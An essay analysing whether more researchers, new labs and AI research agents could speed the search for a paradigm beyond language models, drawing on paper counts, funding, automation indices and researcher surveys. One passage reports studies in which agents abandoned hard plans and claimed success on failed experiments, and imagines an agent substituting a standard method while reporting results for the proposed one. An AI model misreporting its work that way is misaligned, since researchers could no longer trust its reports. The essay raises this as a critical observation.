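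There is also evidence that researchers have not lost all interest in methods other than language models. Khanbayov and Kurban count 138 papers on reinforcement learning in 2017 and 1,202 in 2025, a rise from 5.6% to 6.1% of the total, though many of the recent ones probably use it to train language models. Researchers also quickly took up diffusion models, which became the main method for generating images. Papers on them rose from almost none before 2021 to 2,101 in 2025.

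### Laboratories that pursue something else

Investors have also begun to fund alternatives to language models. Over the past two years, well-known researchers have left large AI companies to found what journalists call "neolabs". Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, lists seven and notes that there are others. Several of the best-funded neolabs say they are looking for a different route to general AI, though not all neolabs reject language models.

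| Laboratory | Founded or led by | Money raised | Staff | Stated approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | about $7 billion | about 20 in early 2025 | overlooked aspects of the human brain |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | $1.1 billion | seven cofounders, total unknown | reinforcement learning in simulated worlds |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | about $1 billion | – | world models |
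| Emulate | former Google DeepMind researchers | in talks for up to $700 million | – | world models |
| Core Automation | Jerry Tworek | – | – | continuous learning |

Safe Superintelligence has by far the most money and discloses the least. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts its total funding at $7 billion. That roughly matches The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*, which relays a report that the company had raised more than $3 billion before Nvidia added several billion in July 2026. In the announcement of that deal, Sutskever described the company's research as concerned with the brain. In early 2025, he was telling associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb", according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*.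 But Globes expects the company's first release to be a language model of some kind, so part of this money may go toward extending the current paradigm.

Ineffable has described its plan in more detail. Silver led much of the work on DeepMind's game-playing programs, including AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. In City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*, he compares human data to a fossil fuel, which is convenient but runs out, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. Ineffable wants to train agents in simulated environments, where they can acquire abilities that nobody has written down. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* adds that these agents would keep adapting for months or years instead of stopping when training ends. Both features address critics' complaints about language models.

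AMI Labs announced its funding in March 2026, a few months after LeCun left Meta. Its systems are meant to learn how the physical world behaves, mainly from video and other sensor data. Emulate's founders worked on Genie, Google DeepMind's world model. Dina (2026) reported in September that they had yet to close their first funding round (*Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). Tworek helped build OpenAI's reasoning models before he started Core Automation.

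The three laboratories with completed funding rounds have raised a total of about $9 billion since 2024. Anthropic paid nearly $10 billion for compute in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for the year. The gap in staff is probably even larger. If each of the three laboratories employed 100 people, which may be an overestimate, together they would have about 3% as many employees as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

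The gap in research budgets is smaller than the gap in these totals. Sutskever argued in his 2025 interview that his larger rivals spend much of their money on serving customers, sales staff and separate teams for different products, which leaves less for research than outsiders assume. Spending figures for 2024 partly support him. OpenAI's compute for research and development, including work on its next models, cost about $5 billion that year. The three laboratories have now raised nearly twice that sum, and more than twenty times what Anthropic, already a leading laboratory, paid for compute in 2023. If finding a new method takes as little compute as the transformer did, a lack of money will not prevent these laboratories from finding one.

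Some of this effort was already under way at large companies. Silver, Sutskever and the founders of Emulate all did unusual work there before they left, and four of Ineffable's six latest cofounders came from Google DeepMind. Each departure moves an existing researcher to a neolab, which changes how they divide their time because a neolab doesn't need to improve a chatbot every few months. Google and Nvidia have invested in both Safe Superintelligence and Ineffable, which suggests that even companies with a large stake in language models want some protection in case those models fail.

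Secrecy reduces what the field gains from these bets. Safe Superintelligence discourages employees from naming it on their LinkedIn profiles, and applicants have to leave their phones in a signal-blocking box before an interview. If its approach fails, other groups may not find out, and one may spend years on the same idea.

The hardware lottery also affects the new laboratories. Nvidia's investment gives Safe Superintelligence access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's latest computing platform. Adshead (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* that Ineffable will use the same platform through Google. Both laboratories will have reason to favour ideas that run well on it. Exame also reports that Safe Superintelligence and Nvidia will work together to improve the chips, so a laboratory with enough money may be able to adapt the hardware to its ideas.

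### A small share of a much larger field

Even if only a few percent of researchers look for alternatives to the current paradigm, there may be more of them than in 2017. The five conferences accepted 2,445 papers that year and 19,800 in 2025, about eight times as many. If 12% of the 2025 papers were part of the search for a successor, they would equal the number of papers accepted on all topics in 2017. Whether the share is that high depends on which papers count as part of the search.

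| Papers counted as looking for alternatives | Number in 2025 | Compared with all papers in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| World models and state-space models, by keyword | 82 | 3% |
| The same, plus all reinforcement learning | 1,284 | 53% |
| Every paper without a language-model keyword | 16,080 | 660% |

State-space models, in the first row, could replace the transformer's central calculation, which compares every token with every other. A passage ten times as long therefore needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. A state-space model carries forward a compact summary as it processes the text, so its work grows only tenfold for the same increase in length.

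A plausible estimate is between a few hundred and perhaps two thousand papers, somewhat fewer than the whole programme of 2017. The first row of the table is too low because its keyword counts leave out papers that describe the same ideas in other words, as well as any approach that has no established name. The last row is too high because it includes thousands of papers on medical images, privacy and similar subjects whose authors have no interest in a new core method. The middle row includes a good deal of research that improves language models.

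In 2017, most of the field was applying or refining deep learning. Only a minority of papers looked for a new core method, and only a few groups were trying to replace recurrent networks. A better comparison is between the number of people looking for alternatives then and now. Because the field has grown eightfold, that number has risen unless their share of the field has fallen to an eighth or less of what it was. If their share has halved, about four times as many people are now looking, and with parallel returns (λ) of 0.5, the search goes about twice as fast.

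The figure for growth is uncertain. ICML (2026) reports 2,429 attendees in 2017, more than 8,000 in 2025 and 20,456 at the opening of the 2026 conference, excluding online attendees. Attendance has therefore grown about threefold or about eightfold, depending on whether 2025 or 2026 is typical. The number of accepted papers has grown fifteenfold, from 431 to 6,552. This probably overstates the growth in researchers, because each may now write more papers with help from language models.

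Records for 2012 are poorer. Of all the AI papers that Klinger and colleagues found up to 2020, only 6% appeared in or before 2012. A research direction that attracted one in sixteen of the later papers would have about as many papers as all the earlier ones combined. Part of that growth came from more AI researchers posting preprints, which few did in 2012.

These numbers also leave out compute. A doctoral student with access to a few modern chips can run larger experiments than the inventors of the transformer could in 2017. More effort probably goes into looking for alternatives now than before either of the last two paradigms, although it is a smaller share of the total. The number of people doing this work has likely grown a few-fold at most, far less than the growth in the frontier laboratories' staff and spending would suggest.

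### Whether laboratories could switch quickly

How much the small share matters depends on how fast everyone else could join in. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander expects that laboratories would need only a few months to try the untested proposals once scaling stalled. If he is right, today's concentration on scaling would delay the next paradigm only slightly, because laboratories can move people and chips as soon as they have a reason to.

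The spread of reasoning models seems to support him. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. Google followed in December, DeepSeek in January 2025 and Anthropic in February. Academic researchers moved nearly as fast. Khanbayov and Kurban count 47 papers with the keyword "reasoning" in 2024 and 216 in 2025. A quarter of the ICLR 2026 posters, submitted as papers about a year after o1's release, showed signs of work on reasoning or on using extra compute when a model answers.

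But reasoning was an easy change. Laboratories could add it to the models they already had, on the same chips, and measure the gain on well-known tests in mathematics and programming. OpenAI had also shown that it worked, which removed most of the risk for everyone else. The spread of reasoning is good evidence that laboratories copy a demonstrated success within months, but Alexander's claim concerns proposals that nobody has yet shown to work at scale.

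State-space models have spread more slowly. Mamba, the design that made them popular, appeared in December 2023. The five conferences accepted three papers with the state-space keyword in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 42 in 2025. Despite this growth, the 2025 total was only a fifth of the total for reasoning. Some developers combine state-space layers with the transformer's central calculation instead of replacing it. The data have no separate count for text diffusion, only a total for diffusion models that also includes images and video. Google showed an experimental text diffusion model in May 2025, when its main chatbots still wrote one token at a time.

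Slow uptake could mean that these methods have lost a hardware lottery, or that they are not good enough to be worth the trouble. It doesn't refute Alexander, since he expects laboratories to ignore alternatives for as long as scaling works, and so far it has. Image generation comes closer to the situation he describes, because diffusion models displaced earlier kinds of image generator. As they did, the number of papers on them rose from about 128 in 2022 to 757 in 2023 and 1,696 in 2024. Khanbayov and Kurban studied five past cases, including transformers and diffusion models, and found that a topic surged across conferences one to three years after it first appeared in some numbers. They chose cases in which the surge came, so the typical promising idea takes longer to surge or never does.

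They also tried to identify such topics in advance by looking for rapid growth, novelty and presence at several conferences. Of the 71 topics that met these criteria in 2022, only 19 (27%) had at least tripled by 2025, compared with 13.5% of all topics. A laboratory that chose from the waiting proposals by popularity would do better than chance but would still be wrong about three times out of four. World models and state-space models meet the criteria now.

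A few months is also little time for a serious test. A final training run of the largest models can last three to five months, so a laboratory could fit in one full-scale attempt, with no time to correct its mistakes. Small experiments would be faster, but they can miss a method whose advantage grows with compute. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that Safe Superintelligence, which has an idea it wants to test at larger scale, expects to need up to 12 months to expand its computing power tenfold. A frontier laboratory would already have the chips, but it would still have to rewrite software tuned for the transformer, possibly while investors were losing confidence.

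Laboratories could therefore plausibly try the proposals within months, though building a leading model from one of them would more likely take a year or two. A laboratory can reassign a thousand engineers in a week, but that speed helps only if someone has already spent years developing a good proposal. If each well-developed proposal had a 5% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works would be 23% with five proposals and 64% with twenty.

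## AI systems as additional researchers

AI systems might do some of the work of developing proposals for a new paradigm. Researchers at the leading companies now give many of their tasks to agents, programs in which a language model plans the work, writes and runs code, checks the results and continues. If agents can search for alternatives to the language model, companies could add them to that search much faster than they can hire people. But if agents can only improve language models, they make it harder for a new paradigm to outperform the current one.

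### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale designed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem and develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic describes AL4 as the level where Claude "leads".

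Claude led 26% of the work covered by Anthropic's index in August 2026, and more than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. No area had reached AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the share Claude led in March at 1%. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. The word "leads" somewhat overstates Claude's role at AL4, because a person has already decided that the task is worth doing.

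OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

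The amount of AI labour is already large. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were running 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human research labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year. But an agent's workday isn't equivalent to a person's. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

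OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Coding, technical help and monitoring of training runs had all grown since January, while high-level planning remained a tiny fraction. Planning takes fewer words than programming, so its small share understates any influence agents have on what researchers try. Still, it fits OpenAI's description of who makes the decisions.

### From faster work to faster progress

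When AI performs a larger share of the work, the pace of research may rise only modestly. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, people would also have to do the remaining 74% about one and a half times as fast as before. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* likewise makes the result depend on the share of tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them, and bottlenecks.

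In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Individual employees report much larger gains. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive. Anthropic thought that a gain roughly ten times as large would be needed to double overall progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough, and reads a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project as requiring about eight times.

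If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, a real fourfold gain in speed would make progress 30% faster on Anthropic's estimate, nearly 60% faster on the AI Futures Project's and about 80% faster on Redwood's.

The fourfold figure is probably too high. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its wording and people's difficulty in judging such effects. METR had seen this difficulty in its own 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now well out of date, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

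None of these measures separates work on a possible next paradigm from work on the next Claude or GPT. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which includes deciding what to try. Agents could take over most of the engineering and greatly speed up a company's work without proposing any new core method.

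### Tests of originality

The best-known test of whether AI can generate original research proposals is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto. They had 49 natural language processing researchers write one proposal each and had a language model write proposals on the same topics. Seventy-nine reviewers scored the proposals without knowing where they came from. The reviewers gave the AI proposals 5.6 out of 10 for novelty and the human ones 4.8, but rated the AI proposals slightly less feasible. Most of the human writers had come up with their ideas for the study, so the comparison was not with their best work.

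In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same team had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned proposals, some from AI and some from humans. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. When reviewers scored the finished projects, scores for the AI ideas fell more from the proposal stage than those for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the human ideas now scored higher on many measures.

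I put more weight on the follow-up because a proposal that only sounds new doesn't help a field. However, both studies used a model from 2024 and covered only ways of prompting language models. No one in either study, human or AI, was asked to propose a replacement for language models.

Agents that also carry out their own ideas have had mixed results. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with a chain of six agents. Three failed while the agents were implementing or evaluating the idea. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted by an experimental conference that required AI systems as lead authors. The agents tended to fall back on what was common in their training data, depart from the plan when it became difficult, and report success when the experiment had clearly failed.

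The habit of falling back on familiar methods could be especially harmful in a search for a new paradigm. An agent told to test an unusual network may replace the difficult part with a standard one, then report results for a different method from the one proposed. A person who reads only the summary would wrongly conclude that the unusual idea had been tested.

Newer agents are much better engineers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but each paper's original authors rejected the agents' results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. But the results are consistent with the failures Trehan and Chopra reported, which suggested that better engineering alone would not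 make the research convincing.

Other results are favorable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, and another that found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human researchers had. It also cites evidence that AI can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

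If the next paradigm is already among the proposals in the literature, good judgment of this kind would help a laboratory test it sooner, as in the search model of Agrawal and colleagues. But AI learns to predict results from past results, so its predictions are least reliable for methods that break with the present paradigm. Human reviewers have the same problem.

### Improvements that soon run out

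Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain how agents can make real discoveries and still leave most of the work to people. They compare the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. An agent is a cheap robot that picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while a person is slower and can reach them all. If h is the share of apples within the agent's reach, the share still on the tree is

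h · e^(−ax − by) + (1 − h) · e^(−ax).

Here x is the money spent on people, y is the money spent on agents, and a and b are the rates at which people and agents find apples. The second term stands for the upper branches, and only spending on people reduces it.

Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and pick them ten times as fast for the same money (a = 0.1 and b = 1, both invented for the example).

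| Spending | Apples left, people only | Apples left, agents only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 75% |
| 3 | 74% | 62% |
| 5 | 61% | 60% |
| 10 | 37% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 60% |

Agents are far ahead at first, but people catch up at about five units of spending, after which spending more on agents achieves almost nothing. The best plan is to spend the first 1.8 units on agents and the rest on people. The agents then give the project a lasting lead, but people still pick the same percentage of the remaining apples per dollar as before. Each new generation of agents can reach slightly higher apples, which brings another jump in progress.

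Cunningham and Shetty find this pattern in a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, 77 records have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4, an average saving of about 4% per record. Contestants credit AI systems with help on four recent records. One of these saved 1.2% by replacing slow code with faster library calls, and another saved 0.9% by merging two operations. By contrast, Muon, an optimizer that people devised, saved 21%, and developers have since used it to train very large models. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI systems because they joined the contest late, when there was less left to improve.

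The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a similar experience when he let an agent work on his own small model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. He had missed all of these improvements but did not consider them groundbreaking. They included small changes to the optimizer's constants and even a different random seed.

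Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied problem by as much as a professional would in about a week, according to one passage, or about a month, according to another. Running the agent twice does not double the benefit, because the first run has already made the easy improvements. This is a serious problem for any forecast that adds agents to the headcount, since a thousand agents might contribute as much as a thousand people on a fresh problem but almost nothing on one that other agents have just worked on.

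AI agents are good at finding simple improvements, and a new architecture has many that nobody has found yet. Agents might do in days much of the tuning that a new method lacks when researchers first compare it with the transformer. Every serious proposal would then get a fairer test, even if a person had to think of it first. I think this is the most likely way for present systems to bring a new paradigm closer. But it works only as far as small experiments can be trusted, and Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do worse at pretraining, where it is expensive to find out whether a change helps at full scale.

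### Narrow and broad capabilities

The apple-picking model largely leaves out what happens when improvements make the agents themselves more capable. Cunningham and colleagues approach this by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while the resulting models gained little at work where success is hard to measure.

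Progress can also be uneven within AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute. If agents make one process ten times as efficient, total compute falls by 45%. If they eliminate that process's compute use entirely, the total falls by 50%, and any further gain has to come from the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a period of acceleration that ends when the part that is easy to improve uses too little compute for further improvements to matter.

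They expect agents to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a finished model cheaper to run, and least where it takes many, such as designing architectures. If they are right, agents will help least with one of the kinds of research most likely to produce the next paradigm.

Better models may make more kinds of work easy to check. For example, an agent that could reliably predict an architecture's full-scale performance from a small experiment would greatly reduce the compute needed to test it. Nobody has shown that agents can do this for methods that differ greatly from the transformer.

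### Whether automation could overcome diminishing returns

Chan and colleagues are more optimistic about how far automated research could go. They count new paradigms among the software advances that AI could produce, along with better data and more efficient training. They argue that if AI matched an expert researcher at about today's running costs, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands. At the current pace of efficiency gains, that workforce would grow another hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

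Diminishing returns would slow a workforce of AI systems down, but perhaps not enough to stop progress from accelerating. In one calculation, which uses published estimates of r, the returns to research effort, between 1.2 and 1.9, the pace of AI progress rises tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year of today's progress would then take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that r stays at that level and that nothing else slows progress. Possible obstacles include a shortage of compute for experiments, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that take three months or more.

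Current AI systems do not seem to add enough to research effort for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues measure models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that, with r at 1, each additional point would have to raise research effort by 15% for progress to accelerate in this way. The reported fourfold gain in productivity came over 16 points, or 9% a point.

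The result is sensitive to r. If r is 1.9, the highest of the central estimates that Chan and colleagues use, the threshold falls to about 8%, and 9% would just pass it. But the 9% depends on a survey answer that is very likely too high, and on counting a gain in employees' productivity as an equal gain in research effort, although employees are only one of the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve. Their negative verdict is therefore reasonable for the past two years but much less certain for the next two.

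For the next paradigm, the important assumption is that agents can reach expert level at all parts of research. The estimates of r come from improvements to existing methods, and Chan and colleagues' examples of new paradigms are the reasoning models, which people developed. If the feedback loop raises only narrow capabilities, it could produce an extremely efficient language model that still doesn't learn on the job. If it also raises originality, AI systems built on the present paradigm might find the next one, and the number of human researchers would hardly affect when it arrives. We can't tell from existing trials which outcome is more likely, because they all tested agents from before such a loop.

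### Many copies of one model

Trammell's concern that copies of one model share their biases applies even to agents that match individual researchers. Si and his colleagues found a sign of this in their first study. They had the model generate 4,000 short ideas on each topic, and only about 200 remained after they removed duplicates. The model had almost stopped producing new ideas long before it reached 4,000.

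Copies of one AI model may add less to a search for new ideas than the same number of people, because the copies share blind spots. Suppose 100 people are looking for an idea, and each has an independent 1% chance of finding it in a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Now replace them with 100 copies of a model that has a 95% chance of being unable to find the idea. If the model is able to find it, each copy has an independent 20% chance of doing so in a year. Each copy's overall chance is 1%, the same as each person's, but the chance that at least one copy succeeds is only 5%, and a million copies would do no better. Ten copies each of ten different models would have a 37% chance if the models' blind spots were independent, but they probably wouldn't be, since companies train their models on much the same text.

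Scientists who use AI tools also appear to cover a narrower range of topics. Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics shrank by 4.6%, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. The researchers think AI draws people toward subjects with plenty of data, where the tools work best.

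The productivity figures may partly reflect the kind of scientist who adopts new tools early. The narrowing is also small compared with the rise in output, so the number of papers on unusual subjects could still have grown. And for most of the period the tools analyzed data for people who had chosen their own topics, which is different from an agent choosing what to study. The study does show that a large gain for each scientist can go together with a narrower science, which agrees with what Chu and Evans found in large fields. (James Evans worked on both studies.)

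Human researchers are not independent either. They read the same papers, apply for the same jobs and crowd into the same research directions, so 100 people would have less than the 63% chance in the example. But agents are easier to redirect. Myers found that it takes a great deal of money to persuade a scientist to change direction, whereas a laboratory can redirect an agent by changing its instructions. It could have a thousand agents spend a year on ideas too risky for doctoral students, who need jobs afterward.

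Better instructions might also reduce the duplication. A laboratory could give each agent a different set of papers to start from, forbid it to use a transformer, or limit how often agents see one another's results, as in the experiments where partly connected groups continued to pursue more lines of work. Such methods can spread the agents over the ideas a model can think of, but they can't remove a blind spot that every copy shares. They also use chips that could be improving a product, and the people who allocate those chips have the same commercial reasons as before to use them for language models.

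## What AI researchers and forecasters judge

AI Impacts, a project that surveys researchers who publish at the main AI conferences, has asked them to imagine how the last decade of AI research would have gone with half as many people.

### Half the researchers, three quarters of the progress

AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and 738 replied. Each person received a random selection of the questions. One question asked them to suppose that AI had received half the researcher effort over the past decade, say 500 researchers of the same quality instead of 1,000, and then asked, "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?" Similar questions varied four other inputs.

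| Imagined change | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 25% |
| Half the funding | 35% |
| Half the work on training datasets | 50% |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Hardware costs down 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |

The question about algorithms included a suggestion to imagine conceptual insights coming half as often. The typical respondent thought this would have reduced progress by half, while halving the number of researchers would have reduced it by only a quarter. If researchers matter mainly through the insights they find, these answers imply that half as many researchers would still have found about three quarters of the insights.

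The answers also imply a value for parallel returns (λ). If halving all research effort leaves 75% of the speed, λ is about 0.42, close to the estimate for Stockfish. But the question mentions only people. If compute stayed the same and people have a weight of one third, as in the earlier estimate of research effort, total effort falls by only a fifth, and λ has to be about 1.2 to explain the same loss. The funding question is a better guide because money buys both people and chips. Its median answer, a 35% loss of speed, gives a λ of about 0.6, at which ten times the effort makes progress four times as fast. But half the funding would also have meant smaller final training runs, so some of the 35% loss would come from those rather than from slower progress on ideas.

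AI Impacts asked about the same five inputs in 2023, in a survey with 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that cheaper computing again ranked as the most important input and researcher effort as one of the two least important. The other was progress in algorithms, which had tied for second a year earlier. Opinions on every input varied widely.

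Some people probably misread the question. Grace and colleagues found far more answers of exactly 0% and 100% than they expected. An answer of 100% means that a field half the size would have made no progress in ten years. That is hard to believe, because the field was advancing long before it reached its present size.

Researchers' memories of their own areas fit the idea that growth speeds up progress. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that 60% of respondents in 2023 said progress was faster in the second half of their time in their area, while 17% said it was faster in the first half. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years. But compute also grew over those years, and recent advances are easier to remember.

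In a survey of 400-odd AI researchers by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, more respondents named talent than compute as important to a project's success, and more said that talent limited which projects they took on. These results are compatible with the low ranking of researcher effort, because CSET asked about individual projects. A project leader can gain a great deal by hiring a good researcher away from another group, but the field gains only the difference between what that person achieves in the two places.

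### Whether researchers expect a breakthrough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed researchers for its 2025 presidential panel on the future of the field. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. This does not mean that 76% expect a new paradigm, since some of them may think modest additions to language models would be enough.

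Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers directly whether general AI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Of these, 52.4% said it does, 19.4% thought present methods were sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be.

The same people expected general AI soon. According to Playtech, 22.3% said it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, a total of 66%. Since 66% and 52.4% add up to more than 100%, at least 18% of the sample must have given both answers. Unless they contradicted themselves, these people think general AI needs a fundamental breakthrough that will come within about five years. They are only about 19 researchers, and the poll did not establish whether they based this forecast on the size of the field. Their answers do show that, as Alexander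 argued, people can think language models are not enough without thinking general AI is far off.

### How many ideas are missing

*Do confident short timelines make sense?* covers the reasons for such opinions in a written debate between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who both write about the risks of advanced AI. According to Benson-Tilsen, Demski puts the chance that general AI will be rapidly improving itself by 2029 at around 50%. In comments on his 2023 essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen put the chance of general AI within the next 10 to 15 years at 3% to 10%. Spread evenly over those years, that is between 0.2% and 1% a year.

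Benson-Tilsen argues that a strong mind depends on many algorithmic ideas, of which people have found few. Evolution produced them through an enormous search that varied many features of the brain at once, ran for a very long time and had a rich signal of success in how well each design grew into a working mind. He does not think the abilities of language models are good evidence that researchers are close to repeating this, because he says the models do badly on truly novel tasks and need far more data than people do. He also objects to extending a trend in something as vague as "capability". Someone who saw a search engine display a fine poem, and didn't know a person had written it, might think computers had suddenly learned to write poetry.

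Demski agrees about many of these weaknesses but thinks laboratories can overcome them. He points to two recent changes of method, training on human ratings and then reasoning models, which each raised the limit set by imitating human text. The release of o1 in 2024 persuaded him that the leading laboratories were willing to change methods when progress slowed.

Another participant in the debate objected that Demski could suggest a fix for every weakness Benson-Tilsen named, but there would always be others that nobody had thought of. Demski replied that capability researchers can fail as often as they like, because they can try again. They also don't have to fix everything themselves if language models become good enough at AI research to take over the search.

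He also cites the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as many words as a person encounters while growing up. With some changes to the transformer and repeated passes over the same text, these models have reached roughly the level of GPT-2. This weakens the claim that learning from little data needs a new paradigm, although GPT-2 was a weak model by today's standards.

Retries are also where the number of researchers matters most, though neither man argues about headcount directly. As in Scherer's model, a larger field can test more candidate ideas at once, but Benson-Tilsen thinks the important ideas are not yet among the candidates. More researchers could supply the breadth he credits to evolution, but not its long sequence of steps, each building on the last. The field's benchmarks are also a poor substitute for evolution's signal, which rewards whole minds.

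Vladimir Nesov's reply to the 2023 essay suggests when each view is more likely to be right. Scaling had recently given researchers many new components to experiment with, and people with good intuition can find useful combinations without understanding why they work. If people have tried the obvious combinations and no new components appear for a while, blind search becomes less promising and researchers need deeper understanding. Extra people should therefore help most shortly after a new paradigm arrives. Nesov said he would lower his estimate if scaling stopped producing new abilities or a year or two passed without a significant breakthrough. Benson-Tilsen agreed that the current wave was special but thought it was "a very far cry" from being clearly on the way to general AI.

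A commenter called Max H used evolution to argue for the opposite conclusion. Evolution is a crude method, yet it solved every problem on the way to human intelligence, so there can't be very many independent problems that are all extremely hard. Language models show that people can solve at least some of these problems far faster than evolution did. The weak point of this argument is the inference that people can also solve the rest far faster, since the solved problems may have been the easy ones, as Max H allows.

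The chance of finding every missing idea within five years depends heavily on how many there are. Suppose that general AI needs all of them, that researchers look for them independently and at the same time, and that each has a 50% chance of turning up within five years. The last column shows the chance of finding them all if the search for each one goes twice as fast.

| Missing ideas | Chance of finding all in five years | At twice the speed |
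|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 13% | 42% |
| 5 | 3% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% |

If only one idea is missing, Demski's 50% looks reasonable even without faster research. If five are missing, the chance falls to the low end of Benson-Tilsen's range. Doubling the speed of research would then make success about eight times as likely, so someone who thinks many ideas are missing has more reason to care about research effort, provided it goes into looking for those ideas. If researchers have to find the ideas one after another, all the figures for more than one idea are too high.

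Neither side has a good way to count missing ideas. Nick Tarleton, another commenter on the essay, asked why Benson-Tilsen was so confident that so much was still missing. Tarleton suggested that a clever design that keeps learning after training might need little new theory. When Ryan Greenblatt asked for tasks that AI would not manage soon, Benson-Tilsen named three: inventing many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find interesting, doing insightful science unaided, and matching the language models of the time with 1/300 of the training data. Only the last includes a number, and he added that a small model trained on a large one's internal signals wouldn't count. He had earlier proposed training a model without any mention of angular momentum to see whether it could work out the concept, but later called that example confused.

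### Why expert opinion is weak evidence here

The survey answers are informed guesses, because nobody has seen how AI research would proceed with half as many researchers. A chess programmer can change the amount of testing and watch what happens to Stockfish, but AI researchers have seen only one history of their field. Averaging several hundred answers removes individual errors but not mistakes that most researchers share.

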